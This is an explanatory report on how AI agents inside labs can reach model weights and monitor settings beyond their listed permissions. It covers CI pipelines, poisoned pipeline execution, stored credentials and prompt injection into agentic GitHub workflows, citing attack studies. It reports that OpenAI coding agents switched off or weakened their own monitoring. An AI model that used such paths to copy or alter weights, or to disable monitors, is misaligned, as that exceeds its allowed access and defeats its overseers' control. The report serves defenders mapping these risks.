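# Granted and actual access of AI agents: indirect paths to model weights and monitoring

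## What is the difference between the access an agent is granted and the access it has?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which files, machines and programs. For most of its history, "who" meant a person or an ordinary program, but it now includes AI agents. These are programs that use a language model to choose their own steps towards a goal, running commands and changing files as they go. Companies that develop AI use such agents on their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

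*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that models used inside a company often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, security controls and the weights of other models. Agents need some of this access for their work, and a careful company lists what each agent may use. But an agent may be able to do more than the list allows, even if the list contains no mistakes and nobody breaks a rule.

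### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms for describing access are old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. An investigator can trace an action to a principal, which may be a person, a program or an agent. A permission is one particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file is different from permission to write to it. Many systems keep permissions in an access control list, which is attached to an object such as a file and lists the principals that may use it.

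*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), defines a grant as giving an agent part of its user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The survey also distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from what it may do with them. For example, an email tool can send a document to anyone, even if the agent is not allowed to disclose it.

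A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a given principal. The system checks the credential but often can't verify that the holder is the one its owner intended. Programs need credentials too. Nobody is there to log in when a nightly backup runs, so an administrator creates a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, and gives it the permissions the backup needs.

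A continuous integration (CI) pipeline automatically builds, tests or deploys code when the code changes or on a schedule. Chandramouli, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, lists the usual stages as build, test, package and deploy. Much of this work runs under service accounts. The machine and account that the pipeline uses to execute the code are together called its runner. One principal therefore often writes the code and another, with different permissions, runs it.

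### Weights and monitoring

An AI developer's model weights and its systems for monitoring agents deserve more protection than its other assets. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. The monitoring systems consist of the monitors' code, their settings and the logs they produce. The word "access" is too broad here, because an agent that can copy weights poses a different problem from one that can alter them or one that can alter a monitor.

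An agent that can read the weights can copy them. Delaney and colleagues write that once a copy leaves the company, the model is entirely out of the developer's control, and whoever holds the copy can train away the safety measures, automate their own AI research or misuse the model at scale. Revoking the agent's access afterwards does not affect the copy.

In security terms, tampering with a model's weights is a failure of integrity, while stealing them is a failure of confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that developers and governments have paid integrity too little attention. They divide the possible attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests, but subversion may not. A security tool can flag an altered line of code, but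 planted behaviour is stored among the billions of numbers a model has learned, with no obvious sign of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne also think the most likely route is poisoned training data, which requires no direct edit to the weights. If they are right, permission to write training data is a kind of permission to write weights, even though it would not be classed as such.

Changing a monitor's code can alter what the monitor looks for, and changing its settings can alter which sessions it covers or where its alerts go. The effect of changing logs depends on when someone reads them. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal coding agents after a session ends, with OpenAI's review arriving about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which covers an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI. A reviewer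 who checks a session after it ends can rely only on the record. None of these changes requires a hostile agent. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that coding agents had switched off or weakened monitoring during internal jobs, and it could not yet explain why, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

An account can have read access without write access, or the reverse. A service account that uploads new weights may have no permission to download old ones, and an engineer who can read every log may be unable to edit any. Asking whether an agent can reach the weights therefore involves at least two questions, whether it can read them and whether it can change them.

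### Permission and authority

The standard account of the gap between listed and actual access is decades older than AI agents. The computer scientist Mark Miller set it out with Jonathan Shapiro in 2003, and at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). Miller distinguishes a program's permission, which is what it may do to objects it can access directly, from its authority, which is every effect it can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

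His example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file in which a Unix system keeps its list of user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file, but Bob doesn't. Bob does have permission to send messages to Alice, and Alice writes any text that Bob sends into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, with Alice acting as a proxy. Both programs stay within the rules of the system, and no stolen password or software flaw is involved.

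This conclusion rests on three facts. Two are permissions (Alice may write to the file, and Bob may talk to Alice), which a reviewer could find in the system's records. The third is how Alice behaves when a message arrives, and no access control list contains that. A reviewer who looks for Bob's entry for the file finds none and reports, accurately, that Bob has no permission to write to it.

Miller explains why checking permissions can't assure a security team that Bob will never affect some object. Looking at his current permissions is easy but unsafe, because it can't reveal indirect access. Predicting every permission he will ever acquire is much harder and still unsafe, because he can affect the object through a proxy without ever acquiring permission to access it. The team needs to know Bob's "eventual authority", Miller's term for everything Bob will ever be able to affect. That depends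 on what all the programs involved will do, which nobody can calculate in general.

The way out is to calculate something larger that is certain to contain it. One such set, TA, uses only the layout of permissions and treats every program as potentially hostile, so that any permitted chain of interactions counts. A tighter one, BA, also takes into account the known behaviour of some of the programs. They nest like this:

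EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If a given kind of access is missing from BA or TA, it is also missing from EA, so the team can rule it out. Access that does appear in BA or TA may or may not be in EA. TA is easy to calculate but raises many false alarms, because it assumes that programs do whatever anyone asks of them, and most don't. BA raises fewer, but it requires some knowledge of how the programs behave, and that knowledge must be correct. Miller's original definitions were informal; *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal ones for these notions and their bounds.

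### Ambient authority

A more ordinary reason programs end up with more access than anyone intended is that, on most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the account that started it. The program names a file and an operation, and the operating system allows the action if the account has permission. Security researchers call this ambient authority because the permissions are part of the program's environment, and the program doesn't have to present anything to use them.

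Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. But the operating system, working as its designers specified, gives it all of the user's authority, including the ability to read the user's email.

They also compare two Unix commands that copy one file to another. The first, "cp", receives two file names as text. Because the user could name any file they have access to, "cp" needs all of the user's authority over files to do its job. The second command uses the program "cat" and has the shell (the program that reads typed commands) open the two files first and pass them to "cat" already open. "cat" could then do its job with access to only those two files. An open file passed this way works as a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that, when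 presented, proves that the holder may use the object.

A coding agent usually has the permissions of the account it runs under. If an engineer starts an agent from her own account, it can do whatever that account can do, unless something confines it further. The company may have a written policy about what agents are for, but the operating system doesn't enforce it.

The same thing happens with online services. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through one of the user's access tokens. The user wants a summary of the open issues in one repository (a project's collection of files), which takes two read-only tools. But with a common type of broad token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every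 repository the user can access.

### Nominal and effective privilege

An agent's nominal privilege is the set of rights that permission lists and policies grant it by name. Its effective privilege, or reach, is everything it can read, change or trigger, either directly or through other accounts, programs and tools.

Parkinson and colleagues propose much the same idea in recent work on agents. They define an agent's effective authority at a given time as the set of operations, each on a particular resource, that the agent can cause the whole deployment to perform, whether directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach. An operation counts if the agent can cause it, even if the log records it under another account's name. Because the definition applies to a given time, an agent's effective authority can grow overnight if someone leaves a token in a folder, with no change to any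 access list.

The access a task requires is a third quantity, easily confused with the access an agent is granted and the access it has. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of how much access agents keep after they have used it, gives each a symbol: P for the permissions the current step needs, G for the authority explicitly granted, and A for the authority reachable through active credentials. Excess access is A \ P, meaning whatever is in A but not in P. Some of it may come from generous grants, which is the familiar problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. The rest of the excess is A \ G, access that nobody granted to the agent. A company could trim its grants to exactly what each task needs and still leave this second part untouched. *CreepScope* doesn't measure A \ G because its simulator contains no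 credential or delegation paths, which makes A and G equal by construction.

Whether surplus access counts as nominal privilege depends partly on what the company wrote down. If the assistant's permission list includes the GitHub token with its full scope, all 40 tools are nominal privilege. If the list contains only "summarise issues in this repository", most of them are not, even though the assistant can do the same things in both cases. Miller makes the general point that permission is relative to a frame of reference, whereas authority is invariant.

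Reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time won't reveal the difference between the access it was granted and the access it has, because each permission can look harmless on its own. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) explains that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access to it. The paper adds that an agent's operational reach may depend on other agents whose actions it can influence, including through the content it returns to them.

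### AI permission lists

A company could use an AI permission list to record the access it grants to agents. The list is the last of fourteen metrics that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes for tracking how far AI has taken over the work of AI research and whether people can still oversee that work. It sets out which actions AI systems may take, such as modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models, and accessing sensitive systems or data, and what level of human review or approval each one requires, if any. For each action, the company would report the default, such as "no review required", and any significant deviations.

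They rate the metric as fairly feasible, since a company that uses agents for research has already had to make these decisions and only needs to document them. They also recommend it as a starting point for companies that want to track how automation affects oversight. One difficulty they raise is how finely to describe the actions, which must be specific enough to be meaningful and general enough to compare between companies. This matters for weights and monitoring because a broad entry such as "accessing sensitive systems" could combine copying weights, overwriting them and editing a monitor's settings into one answer.

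Their main caveat is that documented permissions may not match actual practice. For example, they say people might grant exceptions easily or approve requests perfunctorily. Both are plausible. Help Net Security reports that the Oxford and SaferAI analysis describes permission exceptions accumulating through everyday decisions that each seem sensible. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval, but an approval step that rejects 7% of requests is not much of a barrier on its own.

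In both of these examples a person relaxed the rule, but indirect paths are a further cause of the gap and need no such lapse. Nobody made an exception for Bob or approved his request carelessly. A company could refuse every exception, study every approval with care, and still have a permission list that understates what its agents can reach. Stricter reviewers would not help, because the gap comes from how accounts, programs and tools connect. Delaney and colleagues come somewhat closer to covering this in their own template for risk reports, which includes how much model-written code enters production without human review and whether models can escalate their own access. But Bob never escalated his access, and his permissions are the same at the end as they were at the start.

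### An example laboratory

An invented AI laboratory has a single agent, A, whose job is to improve the tests that the laboratory runs on its models. An evaluation repository, E, holds the code for those tests. The agent runs commands and keeps its files on a workstation, H. A ticket bot, B, is a program that receives and handles requests. Elsewhere, the laboratory keeps a checkpoint store, W, containing saved copies of its models' weights, and the monitor settings, M, for the system that watches its agents.

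A has three grants, and this is its complete nominal list:

| Action | Resource | Does A have a grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Write code | Evaluation repository E | Yes |
| Work (run commands, keep files) | Workstation H | Yes |
| Send requests | Ticket bot B | Yes |
| Read weights | Checkpoint store W | No |
| Change weights | Checkpoint store W | No |
| Change settings | Monitor settings M | No |

The three grants are ordinary for an agent with this job, and none of them includes W or M. A permission list in the style of Chan and colleagues would correctly show no authorised access to weights or monitoring. Whether A can reach them anyway depends on facts the table doesn't record: which account later runs the code in E, whose credentials are present on H, and what B does with the requests it receives.

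## How can code written by an agent run with rights the agent lacks?

In the example laboratory, agent A can write code in the evaluation repository E but has no permission to read the checkpoint store W. Every night, a CI pipeline runs the code in E to test the newest model. The pipeline's runner, R, executes that code under its own service account rather than A's. R's account can read W because testing a model requires loading its weights.

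### From an edit to a running job

Suppose A changes how one test computes its score by editing a single file in E, using a permission granted to it by name. At this point A's account still can't open the weights, and nothing has accessed them.

Next, an event called a trigger starts the pipeline, often without anyone having to start it by hand. The trigger can be new code arriving, a comment, a set time of night or another pipeline finishing. On GitHub Actions, the CI service built into GitHub, a file called a workflow lists the triggers, the jobs to run and the steps in each job. According to GitHub (2026), every user with write access to a repository can trigger its workflows by default, but organisations can now let someone contribute code without letting them start the pipeline.

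R then fetches the code in a step called checkout, which copies the repository's files onto the runner's disk. The code runs only when a later step runs the tests under R's account, and ambient authority then gives it all of R's permissions. A's new line of code therefore runs in a process that can read W and use any secrets, the usual CI term for credentials that the system supplies to a job.

The arrangement resembles Miller's example of Alice and Bob, with R as the proxy, but it is easier for a defender to inspect. Alice's response to a message is hidden in her program, whereas the workflow file lists in plain text what R runs, when, and with which secrets. A defender can find the path by reading that file alongside a list of R's permissions.

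How much A gains depends on R's permissions and on whether anyone has to agree to a step along the path. R can read W but can't write to it, so A's reach now includes reading the weights but not changing them. If R ran only code that an engineer had reviewed, the path would contain an approval condition, a step that works only if a named person or independent system agrees. The path would still exist, but A couldn't complete it alone.

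### Poisoned pipeline execution

Security engineers have studied this problem for years under the name "poisoned pipeline execution". OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues common software weaknesses, includes it in its *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks*. (CD stands for continuous delivery or deployment, the later stages of the same automation.) The list is based on the architecture of hundreds of CI/CD environments, discussions with practitioners and published incidents. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?* describes the typical attacker as someone who has no access to the build environment but can change the repository's contents, and so gets the pipeline to run their commands.

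A line of code that deletes files will run with R's permissions whether it was written carelessly or maliciously. Nearly all of this literature assumes an attacker, and the word "poisoned" implies one.

MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes three forms of this attack. In the direct form, someone edits the pipeline's configuration file. In the indirect form, they instead change something that file refers to, such as a script, a unit test or a linter (a tool that checks code for mistakes). In the public form, an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project and relies on the pipeline to run it.

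The indirect form matters most for an agent like A. A laboratory can, and probably should, let only two engineers edit the workflow file, but it can't lock the tests, because writing tests is A's job. Some definitions exclude this case. Gazzillo (2026) assumes an attacker who can modify pipeline code but can't directly access the machine that executes it, and he excludes changes to ordinary program code because anyone who can make them doesn't need the pipeline. That is reasonable if the program is the target, but here the target is the weights, and A's test code can reach them only when R executes it.

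### Files that turn into programs

A reviewer who wants to know what R will execute has to check more than the files that look like programs. Tests and build scripts are code, and a workflow file is largely a list of commands. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* adds configuration files and dependencies (the outside packages a project relies on) to this list, and warns that code can execute without any obvious build step.

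A project usually lists its dependencies in a short text file, and the runner downloads whatever is listed. Palo Alto Networks' *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (2023), a republished edition of the OWASP list, notes that packages often run installation scripts as soon as they are downloaded. Adding a package to the file therefore amounts to choosing a program for R to run, even if no test uses the package.

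A pipeline may save downloaded packages and partly built files in a cache so that later runs start sooner. If a run with few permissions can write to a cache that a more privileged run restores, its files will reach the privileged run without appearing in any change that a reviewer sees. GitHub now gives one high-risk kind of run read-only access to the default branch's cache, although a workflow's author can turn this off.

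Something similar can happen with artifacts, the output files that one workflow leaves for another. GitHub (2020) introduced a trigger called `workflow_run`, which can start a second workflow when a first one finishes. The second has secrets and a token that can write to the repository. A project can run a stranger's code in the first workflow and do the privileged work, such as posting the results as a comment, in the second. This works as long as the second workflow only reads the artifacts. If it executes one, the stranger's code runs with access to the secrets, and GitHub tells workflow authors to treat artifacts from other workflows as untrusted data.

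### Review can come too late

A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, and the main branch is usually the version that everyone else builds on. Companies commonly protect the main branch by requiring a review before anyone merges a change into it, but this rule doesn't control what R runs.

If a push to any branch starts the pipeline, A's code will run as soon as A pushes it to its own branch, perhaps days before an engineer looks at it. Palo Alto Networks likewise notes that pipelines triggered by pull requests or by commits to arbitrary branches run unreviewed code by design, and do so under the pipeline's identity. The engineer can reject the change, but the job will already have finished. Developers reasonably want to see test results before asking for a review, but an early test run doesn't need the same account as the nightly evaluation. The path exists only if the early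 run gets that account.

Branch rules also have exceptions. Palo Alto Networks mentions companies that exempt certain users or branches, and projects that merge small changes automatically. Homebrew, a widely used tool for installing software, merged such changes automatically until a researcher showed in 2021 that this could let malicious code through. Even a strict review of E will never show changes to a shared library that E's code imports from another repository where A can write freely.

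A GitHub project can also put secrets in a protected environment and release them only to runs from approved branches. When someone proposes merging one branch into another, it isn't obvious which branch counts, and checking the wrong one can release the secrets to the wrong run. Under the changes described in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub checks the rule against the reference that the run executes under, rather than the branch that the proposal comes from. A defender reviewing such a rule needs to know which of these the system checks, as well as which branches the rule names.

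### Training jobs and monitors

Most of the literature on pipelines is concerned with product releases. A standard example, which OWASP cites, is the compromise of the build system at the software company SolarWinds, which spread malware to 18,000 customers. Inside an AI developer, the same mechanism matters for jobs that never ship anything to a customer:

| Job | What the job's account needs to do | What an agent might be allowed to edit |
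|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Read weights | Tests, scoring code, scripts that load test questions |
| Training | Read and write weights | Data-loading code, training settings, shared libraries |
| Monitor deployment | Change monitor code and settings | The monitor's tests, build scripts, list of dependencies |

The accounts in the middle column have broad rights because their jobs need them. A training job, for example, has to save checkpoints, so its account must be able to write to where they are stored. An agent permitted only to speed up the data-loading code would then have a path to changing the weights, because that code runs inside the training job. This path is more direct than the poisoned training data that worries Banerjee and Aarne, since it doesn't depend on what the model learns.

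An agent that can edit only a monitor's tests may still be able to change the monitor's settings. Suppose the deployment pipeline runs the tests and installs the new version under the same account, which can write to those settings. Any code the agent adds to a test then runs with that account's rights. An engineer who reviews every change to the detection rules wouldn't notice, because the rules stay the same. Running the tests and the installation under separate accounts prevents this, as long as the installation job doesn't execute anything the test job produces.

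Training also tends to need the company's own machines, which CI services call self-hosted runners. MITRE warns that code on a self-hosted runner may be executing on a host inside the organisation's network. GitHub tells users who run its riskier trigger on these machines to restrict the machines' access to internal resources and never reuse them between runs. Those conditions are reasonable for a ten-minute test but hard to meet for a training run, which needs internal storage and a cluster of machines that the company is unlikely to discard afterwards.

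The account may also have more access than the job needs. Havryliak and Vasylyshyn, in *DevSecOps policy-as-code*, built a tool that finds access tokens in the pipeline settings of GitLab, another service for hosting code, and checks what each token can do. In a simulated organisation with 27 projects, five tokens accounted for 11 violations. One of them served a connection between two projects but could write to 22. Three of the five were personal tokens belonging to human users, including an administrator. Since the organisation was simulated, these figures don't show how common the problem is. But their explanation for it is believable. A token for a whole group of projects takes a moment to create, whereas narrow tokens have to be made one connection at a time.

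### GitHub's pull request triggers

GitHub offers two triggers that show how much can depend on one word in a workflow file. Both respond to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a repository. On a public project, strangers usually make these proposals from a fork, a copy of the repository that they control. GitHub describes the defaults as follows:

| | `pull_request`, from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
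|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The proposed change, merged with the project | The project's default branch |
| Code that checkout fetches | The proposed change, merged with the project | The project's default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

Either combination is safe by itself. A job triggered by `pull_request` runs a stranger's code but gives it almost nothing to misuse. With `pull_request_target`, the job has secrets but runs only the project's own code, which suits chores such as labelling proposals. But an author may choose `pull_request_target` for its secrets and then tell checkout to fetch the proposed code. Fetching it does no harm, but any later step that builds or tests it will run the stranger's code with the project's secrets. Authors do this for ordinary reasons, such as needing packages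 from a private registry for their tests. GitHub says the pattern has caused multiple supply-chain compromises.

GitHub has recently added protections against the mistake. In June 2026 it released a version of its checkout step that refuses the common unsafe patterns by default (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that public repositories would block the trigger unless a policy allows it. The block doesn't apply to private or internal repositories, where an AI developer would keep its training and evaluation code.

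These defaults would do little about A in any case, because they protect a project from outsiders, and an agent with write access to E is a collaborator. GitHub explains that a `pull_request_target` run gets the same trust as a run started by a push, which only collaborators can trigger. The agent doesn't need a fork or a badly chosen trigger, because an ordinary push to the repository may start a job that has the secrets.

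### Agents inside the pipeline

In the cases so far, the agent has written code and a conventional pipeline has run it. Projects now also run agents within their pipelines, to review proposed changes or sort incoming bug reports. To measure how common this is, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, selected 196,938 GitHub repositories in October 2026 that had at least 300 commits and some activity in the past year, whether or not they used agents. A program searched the history of each repository's workflow files for signs of 12 named coding agents. It found agent workflows in 6,345 repositories, and 9,265 such workflows were still present in the latest versions. The inferred tasks were mostly review (38%) and triage (34%), with about 6% for implementing changes.

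Two researchers checked 576 of the program's findings by hand. They confirmed 96% of the matches based on a ready-made component for running an agent, 99% of those based on GitHub's own format for agent workflows, and 82% of those based on a typed command. To look for missed cases, they also read 200 unflagged workflows that contained suggestive keywords and found that 11 ran an agent. The count of 9,265 is therefore approximate, but the data are good enough to compare safeguards.

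Among workflows that start from an issue (a bug report or request) or a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly declare the permissions of the job's token. Of the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target`, 55% restrict who can trigger them, and about 147 do not.

The 19% figure may overstate the risk, because a workflow that declares no token permissions gets the default permissions of its repository or organisation, which may be restrictive. All of these figures describe declarations in public repositories, not observed executions, and Ogenrwot and colleagues caution that their labels aren't definitive security assessments. They collected the data before GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target` was due to take effect.

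For internal agents, limiting the token's permissions matters more than restricting who can trigger a workflow, though it is less common, because it limits what the job can do no matter who started it. Restricting who can trigger the workflow keeps outsiders away, but a company's own agent would normally be a permitted user.

### From text to action

Adding an agent to a pipeline also means that text other than code can act as executable input. Someone who can only write comments usually can't influence a conventional job, which runs code, but an agent that reads those comments may follow text in them as instructions. This is called prompt injection. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows in which text from people with few permissions reaches an agent that has more.

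They began with 1,033 reusable components, or "actions", that GitHub users had published for adding AI to workflows. Only 21 let a project control who may cause the action to run. That fraction somewhat understates how common the control is among actions that call a language model, since 301 of the 1,033 turned out not to call one. Among the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had such a control. With the other eight, a project has to write its own check into the workflow.

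Wang and colleagues describe two patterns. In "prompt-to-agent", outside text enters the agent's prompt and may steer how the agent uses its tools. In "prompt-to-script", the agent only writes an answer, but a later step acts on that answer. Both occurred in a workflow that OpenAI used to label new issues in the repository for its coding agent Codex. The workflow put the title and text of each issue into the agent's prompt, and its settings allowed any GitHub user to start it. A second job then applied the labels the agent chose. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

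To find such cases automatically, they built a detector that treats a workflow as a graph of values. It marks every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and tracks where that value goes. When a marked value enters a prompt, the detector also marks the model's output, since the value may have influenced it. It reports a case if a marked value reaches an agent with tools, or a step that can change something, without passing an effective check on users. An instruction telling the model to ignore injected text doesn't count as a check, because the model reads the instruction along with the injected text.

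The researchers ran the detector on 13,392 workflows. It found a marked path in 881, excluded 362 that had an effective check, and reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. The prompt-to-script pattern appeared in 419 workflows and the prompt-to-agent pattern in 103; some had both. Earlier tools missed the prompt-to-script pattern entirely because they stopped following the text once it entered a prompt.

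The detector's precision is well supported, but its miss rate is less clear. Wang and colleagues found 13 real cases in a sample of 400 alerts that only other tools had raised, but such a sample excludes cases that every tool missed. Severity also varies widely. About four fifths of the confirmed cases could use GitHub's own write operations, which range from adding a label to editing the repository. Four fifths of the confirmed cases involved a single popular action. The researchers accept that some reported paths may be hard to exploit in practice, since the detector reads workflow files without running them.

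The relevant result for a laboratory is that a path can begin with the right to write a comment, which a permission list would be unlikely to include. If an agent in an evaluation pipeline reads comments and holds R's permissions, any agent that can comment might influence what happens under R's account.

### Is a credential within reach?

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories to test whether a job has anything worth taking, which a marked path on a graph doesn't settle. It tried eleven prompt-injection scenarios on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with no person approving runs beforehand. Each scenario counted as one attempt for each provider it was tried on. Of the 23 attempts, 15 succeeded, including 5 of the 10 aimed at credentials. Every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack in the configurations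 tested.

Whether a credential was reachable depended largely on a few settings, including the workflow's trigger. Under `pull_request`, GitHub withholds repository secrets from forks, so an outsider's pull request can't expose the model's API key. The researchers had to switch Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` to make that key available, so their results for that workflow apply only to projects that use the same trigger.

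The checkout step leaves the job's own token on the runner's disk unless the workflow's author sets `persist-credentials` to false. Restricting the agent's tools can also help, since an agent that can't run commands has fewer ways to read the disk. Isbarov and colleagues tested both settings against nine attacks, four of which tried to obtain a credential. Turning off the stored token stopped three of the four and didn't interfere with any of five legitimate review tasks. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four but broke one of the legitimate tasks, which needed to run commands. Neither setting prevented attacks that aimed to make the agent approve a bad change, because those need no credential.

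Tests that simulate the environment miss these details. When Isbarov and colleagues tried the same attacks on three established simulators, one missed 10 of the 14 that worked on the live system and the other two missed all 14. The simulators did not include the token that a real runner keeps on its disk. A security team that studies only how a model responds to hostile text could overlook the same details.

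The success rates are rough, as each scenario ran only five times, and they will soon be out of date. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted injected text both in pull requests and in the configuration files that agents load as instructions, while several other models did not. The settings should matter for longer, since a job can't expose a credential that it doesn't have. One defence, which runs the agent only for people on a list of trusted authors, stopped all nine attacks. It would not stop A in the example laboratory, because A's account would be on the list.

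## How do credentials in an agent's environment extend its access?

Suppose an agent runs its commands on a workstation that an engineer once used to copy a finished model into a checkpoint store. She saved a key in a settings file and never deleted it. The key belongs to the service account that uploads new weights, which can write to the store but can't download anything from it. The agent can read the settings file because its work includes reading files on the workstation. If it uses the key, the store will accept its changes to the weights as if they came from the service account.

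A could already read the weights through the nightly pipeline, and with this file it can also change them. The permission lists allow A to work on H and U to write to W, and the only connection between the two entries is a line of text in this file.

### Bearer credentials

U's key is a bearer credential, which gives its rights to whoever holds it. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for bearer tokens, specifies that every holder can use a token in the same ways, without having to prove that it also has a secret cryptographic key.

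Even if Agent A can only read the settings file, credentials in it might let the agent overwrite weights on another machine. Whoever approves read-only access therefore needs to know what the files contain.

A token can limit what its holder may do and for how long. In Jones and Hardt's example, an access token expires after one hour. But the server also sends a refresh token, which a program can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. A program that can read a folder containing both may therefore have access for far more than an hour. Plain API keys, which programs use to call online services, are often worse. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that they give broad access to a service and do not prove who is calling.

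Some newer tokens work only with a cryptographic key that the intended program holds, so a copied token is useless without the key. This helps against a thief on another machine, but less against an agent on the same machine if the agent can read the key or get the program to make the request.

### Where credentials sit

Engineers rarely hand a credential to an agent on purpose. More often the agent starts work in a place where credentials already are. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists some that coding agents inherit from a developer's machine, including keys for logging in to other computers, GitHub tokens and saved cloud logins. The rights an agent gains, and how long it keeps them, depend on the place:

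| Where the credential sits | Whose rights the agent gains | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The account that the key or token belongs to | The variable disappears with the session, but the key works until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Configuration file | The person or service account whose key someone saved | Often indefinitely |
| Command-line login session | The employee who logged in | Until the session expires or she logs out |
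| Cloud instance identity | The machine's own account | As long as the agent can run on the machine |
| Log | Any account whose credential a program printed | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it |

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. Developers put keys in environment variables so that scripts can find them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a secret in the environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reaches the commands the agent runs, the local tool servers it starts, and its hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. The handbook adds that a line in the agent's instruction file telling it not to read secrets is a preference and is not enforced. The controls that are enforced each cover only some of the routes. For example,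 one setting removes a variable from commands inside the agent's sandbox (a restricted area for running code), but hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox and still receive it.

Configuration files tend to stay in place after people stop needing them. The engineer who saved U's key needed it for an afternoon, but if the key has no expiry date, it will work until somebody revokes it, which may be long after she has moved to another team.

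An agent can use a saved login session without seeing a credential. When an engineer logs in to a cloud service from the command line, perhaps confirming on her phone, the tool saves the session so that she doesn't have to log in again for every command. An agent running under her account can use the same tool, which will act with her access. The phone confirmation doesn't prevent this, because she has already given it.

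A cloud instance identity belongs to a rented virtual machine rather than a person. The cloud platform supplies temporary credentials to programs on the machine that request them, so there may be no file for a defender to find and delete. These credentials expire quickly, which protects well against someone who copies one and uses it elsewhere. But the platform keeps issuing new ones, so the short lifetime does little to limit an agent that stays on the machine. If an administrator let the machine write to W for one job, every other program on it may have gained the same right.

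Credentials can also appear in logs, a less obvious place to look. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, partly because servers are so likely to log the addresses. A program may also print a credential while a developer is debugging it, and a CI job may print its secrets. Companies often let many people and agents read logs but not access the weights, so a single printed key can give those readers access they were not meant to have.

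### Measurements of exposed credentials

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that adds an ability to an agent, such as searching the web or sending email. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a large public marketplace. They narrowed these to 3,156 candidates by searching for credential-related words and analyzing the code.

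They then ran each candidate skill in an isolated container with a coding agent and fake credentials, each carrying a unique marker so that they could trace a leak to its source. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions in the material it processed. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that showed suspicious behaviour by hand and confirmed that 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. They judged 83 of these to be malicious and the other 437 careless.

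The careless skills contained 1,371 problems, and 1,007 of them (73.5%) involved credentials appearing in printed output, mostly from leftover debugging messages. Agent software doesn't just show this output on a screen but also puts it in the model's context, the text the model works from. The agent then has the credential without having opened any file, so a rule against reading secret files wouldn't prevent this. Another 249 problems were credentials written directly into a skill's files. After developers removed such credentials from their own repositories, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 independent copies.

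The 3.1% is probably an underestimate for this marketplace, because any skill the first searches missed could not be caught later. It is weak evidence about an AI developer's internal tools, which may be reviewed more strictly, or less strictly because nobody outside the company sees the code. Because the tests used fake credentials, they measured how skills handle secrets, not how many working keys are exposed.

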